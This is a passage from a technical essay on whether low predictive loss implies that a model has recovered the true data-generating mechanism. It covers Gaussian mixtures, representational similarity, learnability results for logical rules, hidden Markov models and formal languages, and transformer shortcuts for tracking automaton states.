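Suppose a model misses u altogether, giving it a variance of 1 instead of 1.5, but has the right variance in every other direction. Its excess log loss is ½(β − ln(1 + β)), which is 0.047 in natural-log units, or 0.068 bits per data point. If the data have 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.00007 bits per dimension. For comparison, sampling noise at 4 samples per dimension adds about 140 bits per data point to the estimated model's loss. Someone tracking the loss as the dataset grew would have no practical way to tell when the model had recovered u.

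A different measure, the maximum-sliced distance, can detect it. This distance is the largest mismatch between two distributions along any single direction, which for these Gaussians is half the largest error in variance. When β is large enough, the distance shrinks in proportion to √(1 − Q) as Q approaches 1. For β = 0.5 it doesn't help, because the largest error in variance then always comes from noise in other directions.

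### Diffusion models and photographs

The variance in photographs falls off gradually from coarse patterns to fine ones, rather than having one strong direction against an even background. When Maillard and Goldt fitted their linear model to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, Q was already high with few images, because any two models match on coarse patterns of light and dark.

They corrected for this by splitting each image into spatial frequencies, scaling every frequency to the same variance, and comparing the leading directions of the remaining correlations. This corrected overlap jumped sharply at a certain dataset size, both on CelebA and on patches of ImageNet photographs. As a control, they randomly shifted the phase of every frequency in every CelebA image, which destroys the correlations between frequencies but preserves the variances. The corrected overlap then stayed near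 zero, while q and the original Q didn't change. So q can be high even on images with none of this structure.

Maillard and Goldt also trained diffusion models on separate, increasingly large subsets of CelebA. The corrected overlap again had a sharp transition in the images these models generated, and also in images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated with a different network and sampling method. Because nobody knows the true hidden factors of celebrity photographs, the corrected overlap here measures only whether two models agree on the strongest remaining correlation. This is weaker evidence of recovery than an overlap with a known u.

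The exact theory covers only Gaussian data and a model that is linear in its noise. Maillard and Goldt expect the separation to be larger in some other settings. In independent component analysis, where the hidden direction is not Gaussian, recovery in d dimensions takes at least on the order of d² samples, or about a million when d is 1,000, whereas a few thousand are enough for convergence in the linear model. Maillard and Goldt leave open how to extend the analysis to transformers that generate text.

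### Nearly equal probabilities, unrelated vectors

The previous section showed that if two next-token models give exactly equal probabilities, their history vectors are linear maps of each other, provided that the vectors are varied enough. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this result doesn't extend to nearly equal probabilities when nearness is measured by KL divergence. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose history vectors are far from any linear relation.

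A small version of their construction uses an image classifier, which has the same mathematical form with labels in place of tokens. Model A places the label vectors for car, truck, ship and horse at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle of radius ρ, and gives each image a vector of length 1 that points at its label. Model B swaps the positions of truck and ship, along with the vectors of their images. Linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Car is opposite ship in model A but opposite truck in model B, so no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

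Both models give "car" the same high probability when shown a car, and differ only in which wrong label is least likely. The KL divergence between them is 0.048 bits per image at ρ = 5, 0.0007 at ρ = 10, and 0.00000006 at ρ = 20. The image vectors do not change as ρ increases.

KL divergence permits this because it weights each label's log-ratio by the label's probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds about 0.00001 bits to the KL divergence. But the linear result depends on equations between log-probability ratios, log(p(y)/p(y₀)), and the equations that determine the vectors count unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. In those ratios, the two models differ by 6.9 in natural-log units.

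Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models. As they increased ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for vectors that are linear maps of each other, never rose above 0.001. A corollary is that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have vectors that are far from linearly related.

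This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish that training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with two-dimensional vectors that they could plot. In one run the truck images lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their vectors was only 0.55. This pair illustrates similar loss with different internal vectors, but because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, it doesn't test what happens when the probabilities nearly agree. Networks in normal use also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to arrange the categories.

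### Distances that do carry over

Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance, the log-likelihood variance distance, under which close models do have similar vectors. For each label, it takes the log-probability that each model assigns, rescales it by how much that model's log-odds for the label vary over inputs, and measures how much the difference between the models varies from input to input. It then does the same with labels and inputs swapped, and keeps the largest value. The distance doesn't weight labels by their probability, so disagreements about unlikely labels count in full. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

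Their theorem guarantees that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 0.25 with two dimensions, or below 0.0005 with 1,000. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

In experiments, the relationship was stronger than the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task in which the label depends on a point's angle from an axis, using twenty random seeds for each of five widths. Wider networks were closer to one another in the new distance and had more similar vectors. Roeder and colleagues had found the same tendency with larger models and datasets. Training may therefore favour agreement that a small KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee.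 Agreement between networks is still not the same as recovering the data's hidden factors, as the case of β = 0.5 shows.

Another way to restore the guarantee is to rule out very small probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if both models give every label a probability of at least τ, the squared distance between their logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. A small KL divergence then limits how dissimilar the vectors can be. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would only guarantee a squared distance below about 2,300. Real language models give many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, which makes the factor even larger.

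### Mixtures that almost coincide

Statisticians met the same difficulty with Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture generates each data point by picking one of several Gaussian distributions at random and sampling from it, without recording which one it picked. In the 1890s, Karl Pearson conjectured that 1,000 crabs from near Naples belonged to two species, and tried to work out each species' distribution from the pooled measurements. *Disentangling Gaussians*, by Kalai, Moitra and Valiant, describes how he solved a ninth-degree polynomial by hand to do it. He worried that two very different mixtures might produce almost the same data.

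Unlike the rotated Gaussian variables of the previous section, these mixtures are uniquely determined by their distributions, apart from the order of their sources. However, *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Moitra and Valiant, 2010) proved that the difference between the distributions of two different mixtures can be exponentially small in the number of sources.

The construction starts from a Gaussian with variance 2, which is the distribution of the sum of two independent draws from Gaussians with variance 1. Rounding the first draw to a grid before adding the second turns this distribution into a mixture of Gaussians with variance 1, centred on the grid points, with weights that follow the bell curve. The second draw blurs out almost all trace of the grid.

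Even coarsely spaced sources can produce a distribution that is almost identical to a single Gaussian. One example is a mixture of eleven sources centred at the integers from −5 to 5, each with variance 1. In the middle of the range, the density of this mixture differs from that of the single Gaussian by at most about 0.01%. The KL divergence is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ bits per data point, so an observer would need hundreds of millions of data points to tell eleven sources from one. A model with the single Gaussian would have an almost perfect loss on data from the eleven sources but would be wrong about the sources' number, positions and variances.

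Moitra and Valiant add the same set of evenly weighted Gaussians to both sides, so that both mixtures have many sources and none has a negligible weight. The resulting mixtures, with up to k sources each, are within about e^(−k/30) of each other in statistical distance (half the total absolute difference between the two densities). Yet every way of pairing the sources of one with those of the other leaves some pair that differs by more than a quarter in weight or in statistical distance. The number of samples needed to tell the mixtures apart therefore grows exponentially with k.

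The exponential growth comes from the number of sources. Kalai and colleagues show that for any fixed number of sources, two mixtures whose parameters differ by ε, and whose weights are not too small, must differ in distribution by at least some fixed power of ε. They prove this by comparing the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to the power 4k − 2 for k sources. For Pearson's two species that is six averages, the number he used. A model that fits two-species data closely enough has therefore found approximately the right species, so Pearson's worry was unfounded in that case.

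The overlap between sources also affects whether a learner can recover them. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Regev and Vijayaraghavan, 2017) studies how far apart the centres of many round Gaussians must be for a learner to find them with a moderate number of samples. Moitra and Valiant's result rules out doing so when the separation shrinks towards zero. Clustering methods succeed when the sources hardly overlap, because each data point can then be traced to its source.

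Fitting the overall distribution requires none of these conditions. Moitra and Valiant show that, for any fixed number of sources, a learner can match a mixture's density using a number of samples that is polynomial in the dimension and the desired accuracy, however much the sources overlap. The learner can drop a source of negligible weight, or merge two that nearly coincide, with almost no effect on the fit.

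## Processes that are hard to identify but can be predicted

A learner can match the density of a Gaussian mixture without finding its component Gaussians. It can also predict the output of logical rules, hidden Markov models and formal languages without identifying them. In some cases the data determine the mechanism, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, while a predictor that works differently is easy to find. These cases are relevant to premise 3 of Sutskever's argument, that training finds the true mechanism.

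### Answering in a different form

In learning theory, a proper learner must output a hypothesis of the same form as the rule that produced the data, while an improper learner may output any form that predicts accurately.

Suppose each example consists of 100 true-or-false variables and a label, and the label is true when

(a and b) or (c and d)

holds for four of the variables. The learner doesn't know which four. The rule has an equivalent form, a conjunction of four two-variable clauses:

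(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

If a and b are both true, every clause contains one of them, so all four clauses hold. The same goes for c and d. Otherwise, each pair has at least one false variable, and the clause that joins those two fails.

A learner can find the clauses by elimination. It starts with every clause made of one or two variables or their negations, or 20,000 clauses for 100 variables. It deletes any clause that an example labeled "true" violates, and it predicts "true" only for inputs that satisfy all the remaining clauses. The four correct clauses are never deleted, so the learner never wrongly predicts "true". Each time it wrongly predicts "false", it deletes at least one clause, so it makes at most 20,000 mistakes however many examples it sees.

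When each conjunction has only two variables, a learner could also find the original form by trying all of the roughly 200 million candidates. Trying every candidate becomes impractical when the conjunctions can have any number of variables. Elimination still works, because pairing each variable in one conjunction with each variable in the other always gives two-variable clauses. But Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that no efficient learner can reliably find an accurate rule written as two conjunctions joined by "or", unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

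The proper learner's task is hard because it can't tell from the labels which of the two conjunctions made an example true. Pitt and Valiant showed that sorting the true examples between the conjunctions can encode the known hard problem of splitting a set of objects into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. The clause learner doesn't need to sort the examples, since every true example satisfies all the correct clauses.

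The clause learner can predict well without full behavioural recovery. If another variable e happens to be true in every training example with a true label, the clause "e" survives, and the learner will wrongly reject valid inputs in which e is false. If only the correct clauses survive, the learner has full behavioural recovery, but it still checks a list of clauses instead of evaluating two conjunctions. One could work out the conjunctions from this list, because two variables from the same conjunction never share a clause. Pitt and Valiant's result means that the training examples aren't guaranteed to be varied enough to leave only the correct clauses.

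### Predicting a hidden Markov model from a short window

For hidden Markov models, the simpler predictor sees only the last ℓ symbols. It knows the true probability of each next symbol given those ℓ symbols, but it has no hidden states. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) compared it with an ideal predictor that knows the whole process and the entire past. They proved that the simpler predictor's average excess loss is at most I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between past and future, or the number of bits that knowing the past saves in encoding the future. A window of I/ε symbols therefore keeps the average excess loss at or below ε.

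In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so I is at most log₂ n for n states. With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, and a window of 1,000 symbols has an average excess of at most 0.01 bits per symbol, even if the process has dependencies that span far more than 1,000 symbols.

The proof divides the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols. Everything before a block carries, on average, at most I bits of information about the block. The chain rule for mutual information splits this total into one term per symbol. For a block that starts at time τ, this gives

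Σ I(past before τ ; x_t | x_τ, …, x_{t−1}) ≤ I,

where the sum runs over the ℓ symbols x_t of the block. Each term is exactly the excess loss, at that symbol, of a predictor that remembers only the current block. Its average excess is therefore at most I/ℓ. A predictor with a window of ℓ symbols always sees at least as much, so it does at least as well. Intuitively, if a symbol surprises the window predictor but not the ideal one, that symbol reveals something about the distant past, and the predictor can use this information for as long as the symbol stays in its window.

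Sharan and colleagues show that the window can't be much shorter in general, using a source that emits random bits and then repeats some of them. Suppose each cycle consists of 990 fair coin flips followed by a copy of the first ten. A predictor that tracks its position in the cycle but has a window of 989 symbols has no access to the bits being copied, so it can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each value of every symbol. Its loss is 1 bit per symbol, only 0.01 bits above the minimum of 0.99, even though it misses the source's only rule. With a window of 990 symbols, it could predict every copied bit.

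Sharan and colleagues therefore regard their theorem as partly a negative result. They argue that the main message of a narrative doesn't lie in any single short segment, so average error is a poor measure of progress towards models that capture long-range structure. They suggest testing models only at chosen points in a sequence, as question answering does, or giving more weight to less common symbols.

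The theorem concerns a predictor that already has the right probabilities for each window. Learning them by counting what followed each window requires a sequence whose length is exponential in the window length, with the number of different symbols, d, as the base. With two symbols and a window of 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, or about 10³⁰¹. A hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and two symbols has only about a million parameters. For a fixed accuracy, a learner with unlimited computing time would need data roughly in proportion to that number.

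Sharan and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap, because for some sources an efficient learner would find accurate prediction as hard as recovering a hidden secret. Their main result assumes that it is hard to distinguish random sets of logical constraints from sets that a hidden assignment of the variables mostly satisfies. Under this assumption, some families of hidden Markov models require an efficient learner to see at least d^(c·log n/ε) symbols, for some constant c, before its average error falls below ε. For two-symbol sources, they use a simpler construction that emits random bits, followed by the parities of several secret subsets of those bits, with occasional errors. A learner that can't work out the subsets has to treat the parity bits as coin flips, and finding subsets from noisy parities is the standard hard problem that also limits Peng's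 method for hidden sets.

Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, give the example of a process that hardly ever changes state, which is easy to predict but impossible to identify. Suppose it has two states, emits its current state as a symbol, and switches once in a billion steps on average. After 1,000 identical symbols, nobody can tell whether the switching probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion. But a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.999 to the symbol repeating has a loss of only about 0.0014 bits per symbol until a switch occurs.

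Han and colleagues also show that prediction doesn't require identifiable parameters. For hidden Markov models with a fixed number of states and symbols, their method runs in polynomial time, and its excess loss after n symbols shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Earlier bounds, based on the window approach, shrank only in proportion to 1/log n. Ignoring constants, the two rates give 0.000014 and 0.07 at a million symbols. The exponent in the running time grows with the number of states and symbols, so the method is practical only for small models. If the number of different symbols grows as a fixed power of n, and there are enough hidden states, they show under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can make the excess loss approach zero as n grows.

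### Generating a language without identifying it

In 1967, Mark Gold formulated a model of learning a language from examples alone. A language here is an infinite set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one and lists its strings in any order, with every string eventually appearing. The learner guesses the language after each string and succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed, even when the candidates are the regular languages, those a finite automaton can recognise.

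Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain why with sets of integers in place of strings. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers, "all integers from 0 upward", "all integers from −1 upward", and so on. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". If the learner never does, the adversary lists that entire set, and the learner has failed to identify it. Once the learner makes this guess, the adversary lists −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then lists −2, and so on. If the learner makes the expected guess every time, the adversary ends up listing every integer. The true language is then the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

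Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task so that, after each example, it must output a string it hasn't seen that belongs to the true language. The learner succeeds if every output is correct from some point on. With the integers this is easy, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7 and 8. They proved that a learner can succeed for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

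The general case is harder, because the candidates that fit the examples may have no unseen string in common. Nor can the learner simply use the first candidate that fits. If that candidate contains the whole true language and other strings besides, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may produce invalid strings for ever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's procedure avoids this by favouring smaller candidates. At step t, the learner does the following:

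1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples seen so far.
2. Go through the remaining candidates in order, and mark each one that is a subset of every remaining candidate before it.
3. Output an unseen string from the last marked candidate.

Suppose the true language is the 50th on the list. If any of the 49 candidates before it lacks one of its strings, the adversary eventually lists a missing string and the learner discards that candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, every remaining earlier candidate contains the whole true language, so the true language stays marked. Any candidate marked after it must be a subset of it. Once t has also reached 50, the last marked candidate is therefore the true language or a subset of it, and every output is valid. The learner never finds out that it has reached this point. *Characterizing Language Generation in the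 Limit* (2026), which characterises exactly when generation is possible, makes the more general point that generation can succeed even if several possible targets remain indistinguishable for ever, as long as they share a source of new strings.

### How much of the language a generator covers

The procedure stays valid by choosing small sets, so its outputs may cover very little of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with positive integers in which candidate L_i contains the numbers from 1 to i and every number from 2^i upward. L₃, for instance, is 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 and so on, and L₁ is the set of all positive integers. Suppose the true language is L₁ and the adversary lists the positive integers in order. At step t, the last marked candidate is L_t, whose smallest unseen number is 2^t. The procedure therefore outputs 2, 4,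 8, 16 and so on, which includes only 19 of the first million integers. Identification is impossible for this list of candidates, because any finite set of examples from L₁ also fits a candidate that omits many integers.

*Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures coverage by lower density, which is roughly the fraction of the first n strings of the true language that the generator eventually produces, in the worst case as n grows. The paper gives a generator that always achieves at least 1/8. No deterministic generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the language, because the adversary can always list the earliest remaining string and so take half of the strings. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives a generator that reaches this limit. If the adversary lists only part of the language,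 with lower density α, the generator still achieves α/2.

Cai and colleagues reach 1/2 with a simpler method. Their generator keeps its current candidate for a long time before considering a smaller one, and doubles the waiting time after each change. When an example contradicts the candidate, the generator goes back to an earlier, larger one. It loses at most about 20 of the first million strings to such contradictions, apart from a fixed number at the start. If the adversary has to fix its order in advance, a generator that makes random choices can cover an expected fraction of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and no generator can guarantee more.

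A generator with good coverage may still have a poor hypothesis. Kleinberg and Wei studied generators that output a candidate language at each step and eventually output only subsets of the true one. Some such generators output the true language infinitely often. But for certain lists of candidates, every such generator must also keep outputting candidates that cover a vanishing fraction of the true language. Its hypothesis at any single step might therefore be the true language or a very sparse subset of it.

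Coverage can also be good overall and poor in places. For example, the set of all positive integers except those from 2^k to 2^k + k for each k has lower density 1, but its gaps get longer and longer. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) give this example in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*. They prove that for some lists of candidate languages, every generator that eventually produces only valid strings must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the language almost uncovered. In their later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they determine exactly how much coverage a generator can guarantee in every long stretch. This can be any fraction from 0 to 1/2, depending on the candidates. If the strings are points in two or more dimensions, as when a model represents text by vectors, better coverage of one possible language can require worse coverage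 of another.

According to *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues established that generating a language with full coverage is as hard as identifying it. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) ranks plain generation as the easiest task, generating a fixed fraction of the language as harder, and identification as the hardest.

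These results concern valid output, which does not imply low log loss. In the example above, a generator that outputs only powers of two makes no errors, but a model that gives all its probability to powers of two has infinite loss as soon as 3 appears. To achieve low log loss, a model must assign reasonable probability to everything the source produces with appreciable frequency. The theorems also concern purpose-built procedures with a known list of candidates, and they guarantee only eventual success. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that the number of examples needed can be exponential even for finite families of languages.

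Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a sequence model sound if it continues valid sequences only in valid ways, and complete if it can produce every valid sequence. They cite Gold for the claim that no method can in general learn models with both properties from samples, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan for the claim that soundness alone is possible in theory. They therefore test only for soundness.

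### When prediction is hard too

Prediction can be hard even when a learner may give its answer in any form. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that learning finite automata is as hard as breaking certain cryptographic systems. Their result covers learners that see strings labelled "accept" or "reject" and only have to predict the labels of new strings a little better than chance, by any method. If the cryptography is secure, no efficient learner can do this for every automaton and every distribution of strings.

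In the proof, the strings are encrypted messages, with extra information added so that a fairly small automaton with the secret key built in can decrypt them. The label is one bit of the decrypted message. Anyone can make labelled examples by encrypting messages of their own choice with the public key. A learner that could learn from these examples to label new encrypted messages correctly would have broken the encryption.

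The result doesn't rule out success on one easy distribution, because the hard examples come from a distribution designed to hide the key. For example, suppose an automaton accepts a string of bits if it contains one particular pattern of 40 bits. A random string of 100 bits contains the pattern with a probability of at most one in 18 billion, so a model that always answers "reject" has almost no loss on random strings without learning anything about the pattern. Liu and colleagues also used random strings to train transformers on automata, but they provided the correct state after every symbol instead of a single label at the end, which gave the transformers much more to learn from.

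Prediction can also be hard for a single source with a simple description. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such generators exist. An efficient program that predicted the next bit noticeably better than chance would be such a test, so no efficient predictor can get its loss noticeably below 1 bit per symbol.

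If a generator turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of the whole sequence is at most 128 bits. Someone who knows both the generator and the seed can predict every bit, and writing down the seed takes only 128 bits, or about 0.0001 bits per output bit. With unlimited computing power, an observer who knew the generator but not the seed could find the seed by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, since usually only one would still fit after somewhat more than 128 output bits.

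A network trained on this sequence would neither recover the mechanism nor predict the sequence. Its loss would stay near 1 bit, although the floor is near zero. The clause learner and the window predictor, by contrast, predict almost as well as possible without the true mechanism. Premise 4 of Sutskever's argument, that the loss is close to the floor, is false for this network, so the argument doesn't apply. The failure couldn't be detected from the loss alone, though, because a network trained on real coin flips would have the same loss.

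## How transformers compute an automaton's states without stepping through them

The learners in the previous section missed the true mechanism because finding it was too hard. The rule for tracking an automaton's states can be much easier to find, since it may be tiny and the training data may give the correct state after every symbol. Even then, a network can get every state right without taking the automaton's steps. This bears on premise 3 of Sutskever's argument, that training finds the true way of computing the probabilities.

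A semiautomaton makes one move per symbol, and each move depends on the one before. A recurrent network can imitate this directly, with one update per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the symbols it reads, and each layer works on all positions of the input at once. If it gives the right state after 1,000 symbols, it must have used a method other than one step per symbol.

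### Which shortcuts count

Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each position, a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, using weights it computes from those vectors. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width is roughly the number of units that operate in parallel within a layer.

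Liu and colleagues consider families of networks with one network for each input length T. A family is a shortcut to an automaton if each network gives the correct state after every symbol of every input of length T, and the depth grows more slowly than T. This excludes families whose networks use one layer per symbol.

This definition alone allows some useless solutions. A very wide network of fixed depth could store the answer for every possible input, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. A network could instead process the input in chunks, with each of 100 layers handling 100 bits of a 10,000-bit input. Unless it used the automaton's structure, though, each layer would still need a table of 10³⁰ entries. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the input length and the numbers of states and symbols.

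### Parity by counting

Parity has a one-layer shortcut. The state depends only on how many 1s have come so far, so attention can count them in one step.

There is one complication, because attention produces averages. If each position gave equal weight to all symbols so far, it would obtain 1/2 both after 01, where the state is odd, and after 0011, where it is even. The construction by Liu and colleagues adds a blank position at the start, which contributes nothing to the sum but absorbs some of the weight. At position t, each of the t symbols has relative weight 1 and the blank has relative weight 2T − t. The weights then add up to 2T at every position, and the average is

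(number of 1s in the first t symbols) / 2T.

With T = 100 and the input 0 1 1 0 1, the five positions hold 0, 1/200, 2/200, 2/200 and 3/200. The feed-forward network has four units for each possible total, which together produce 1 at that total and 0 at all others. The output sums these values for the odd totals. This gives 0 1 0 0 1, which stands for the states even, odd, even, even and odd.

The depth stays at one layer for any input length T, while the width grows in proportion to T. The same method works for counting modulo any number. Units with a periodic activation function, such as sine, would remove the growth in width.

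Each total has its own units, so those responsible for a total of 74 have no effect on the answer for 75.

### Composing state maps in pairs

Counting fails for automata in which the order of the symbols matters. Liu and colleagues give a second construction that works for every finite semiautomaton. It uses the map that each symbol defines from the automaton's current state to its next state.

A walker moves along a line with three positions and stays in place when a wall blocks the way. A step left sends positions 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2, and a step right sends them to 2, 3 and 3. Left followed by right sends them to 2, 2 and 3, and right followed by left sends them to 1, 2 and 2. Applying these two combined maps in order gives the map for left, right, right, left, which takes the walker to position 2 from any starting position.

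The maps have to stay in order, but a network can combine any neighbours first. In the first layer, each position composes its own map with the map of the position before it. In the second layer, it composes that result with the one two positions back, then four back in the third, then eight, and so on. After k layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ᵏ symbols. An input of 1,024 symbols needs 10 layers, and a million symbols need 20. Extra positions before the start of the input hold the map "go to the starting state", so every position ends up with the correct state.

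Two attention heads fetch the two maps, and the feed-forward network composes them. The width grows with the square of the number of states and doesn't depend on input length.

The intermediate layers hold the effects of stretches of input rather than states. After five layers, position 1,000 has the combined effect of symbols 969 to 1,000. For random bits, the parity of the number of 1s in that stretch is independent of the parity for the first 1,000 symbols. A probe trained on that position and layer would therefore predict the current parity no better than chance, although the last layer has it exactly. This network has full behavioural recovery on inputs of the length it handles, and state recovery at its output, but it doesn't perform the same computation as the automaton.

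### Constant depth for many automata

The pairwise method needs another layer each time the input length doubles, whereas parity needs one layer at any length. Liu and colleagues show that many other automata also have constant-depth shortcuts. They use a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that every finite automaton can be decomposed into simple parts, much as whole numbers factor into primes.

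Suppose a piece moves around a ring of four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The symbol "advance" moves it one place in its current direction, and "reverse" flips the direction. The order of the symbols matters. From position 0, advancing and then reversing leaves the piece at 1, while reversing and then advancing leaves it at 3. Two counters are still enough to compute its position. The first counts the reversals modulo 2, which gives the direction at every point in the input. The second adds up the advances modulo 4, counting each as +1 or −1 according to that direction. Starting from position 0, the input advance, advance, reverse, advance, advance, advance gives the signed steps +1, +1, 0, −1, −1 and −1. These add up to −1, so the piece ends at position 3.

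A transformer can compute the direction at every step in one layer and the position in the next. This is a cascade, in which the states of earlier units determine the inputs of later ones.

The other basic part is a resettable memory, whose state is the last symbol written to it. One attention head can implement it by giving higher scores to later positions and penalising those where nothing was written, so nearly all the attention weight falls on the latest write.

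An automaton is solvable if it can be built from counters and memories of these kinds. More precisely, any groups of permutations within it must break down into commutative pieces, in which order doesn't matter. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) gives the example of the permutations of three objects, which break down into a cycle of length three and a two-way switch. These permutations have the same structure as a ring of three positions with reversals.

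Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every solvable automaton with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. In their general construction, the width grows in proportion to the input length and doubly exponentially in the number of states. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not how to find them through training.

Some automata allow much smaller networks than the general theorem gives. Tracking a walker on a line of n positions takes only two layers, however large n is, provided the network can take maximums over a set of values. If the line had no walls at its ends, the position would be the starting point plus the sum of the moves. Walls block some moves, so the network can instead find the last time the walker touched one and add up only the moves since then. Suppose the walker starts at the left wall, numbered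 0, and the moves are left, right, right. The moves sum to 1, but the wall blocked the first one. The running sum was −1 at that contact, and subtracting it from 1 gives the correct position, 2.

### Five objects and the limit of constant depth

Constant-depth transformers probably can't track all automata. Liu and colleagues prove that, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no transformer can track a non-solvable automaton on long inputs if its depth is independent of T, its width is polynomial in T, and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with T.

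TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count, such as majority votes over any number of inputs. A fixed-depth transformer with this precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. NC¹ circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking products in a non-solvable group is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most researchers expect that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

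The smallest non-solvable semiautomaton has five states under the definition Liu and colleagues use, which depends only on the maps that the symbols define on the states. They give the number as 60, which is the number of even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). That figure is right if the state has to record the whole arrangement. Suppose instead that a ball is under one of five cups and each symbol moves three of the cups around in a cycle. The state is the position of the ball, and the symbols together generate all 60 even permutations. A network that could follow one ball from any starting cup would also solve the full problem, because five copies side by side would track all five cups. A semiautomaton with fewer than five states can't be non-solvable, because the permutations of four objects break down into commutative pieces.

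The limit therefore applies even to very small automata. A five-state automaton can be harder for a shallow network to simulate than a walker on a line with a thousand positions.

### What training found

These theorems concern what a network could compute. To see what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on the 19 automata mentioned earlier, drawing new strings of 100 symbols throughout training. Each network saw at most a million strings according to the paper's main text, or between 600,000 and 5 million according to its appendix. Either total is tiny next to the 10³⁰ possible strings, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising strings.

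The depth at which the best of 20 runs first exceeded 99% varied between automata. The table gives this depth for seven of them, along with the median of the 20 runs at that depth.

| Automaton | States | Fewest layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Walker on a line | 9 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Ring of four with reversals | 8 | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
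| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| All permutations of four objects | 24 | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Training was unstable: runs that differed only in their random seeds reached very different accuracies, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. One layer is enough for parity in theory, but the median one-layer run got 56.4% of the states right, where guessing gives 50%. These accuracies are per symbol, so a network with 99% accuracy can average one mistake in every 100-symbol string.

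The depths don't correspond to solvability. Seven layers were enough for the even permutations of five objects, which are non-solvable, while the solvable permutations of four objects took 13. Liu and colleagues point out that labels with 60 possible values carry more information than labels with 12, which may make learning easier. All the strings had the same length, so the experiment couldn't show whether depth stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the length. The pairwise method needs only seven layers for 100 symbols.

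Liu and colleagues had some success in interpreting a few simple models, but they don't claim that the trained networks implement the constructions in their proofs. In a four-layer network trained on the nine-position line, some heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly, as a running sum requires. In the last layer, some heads attended strongly to the moments when the walker was at a wall and ignored everything before them. Both patterns match the two-layer construction. For the other automata, the evidence is that a network with far fewer layers than symbols gave the right answers, so it can't have made one move per layer.

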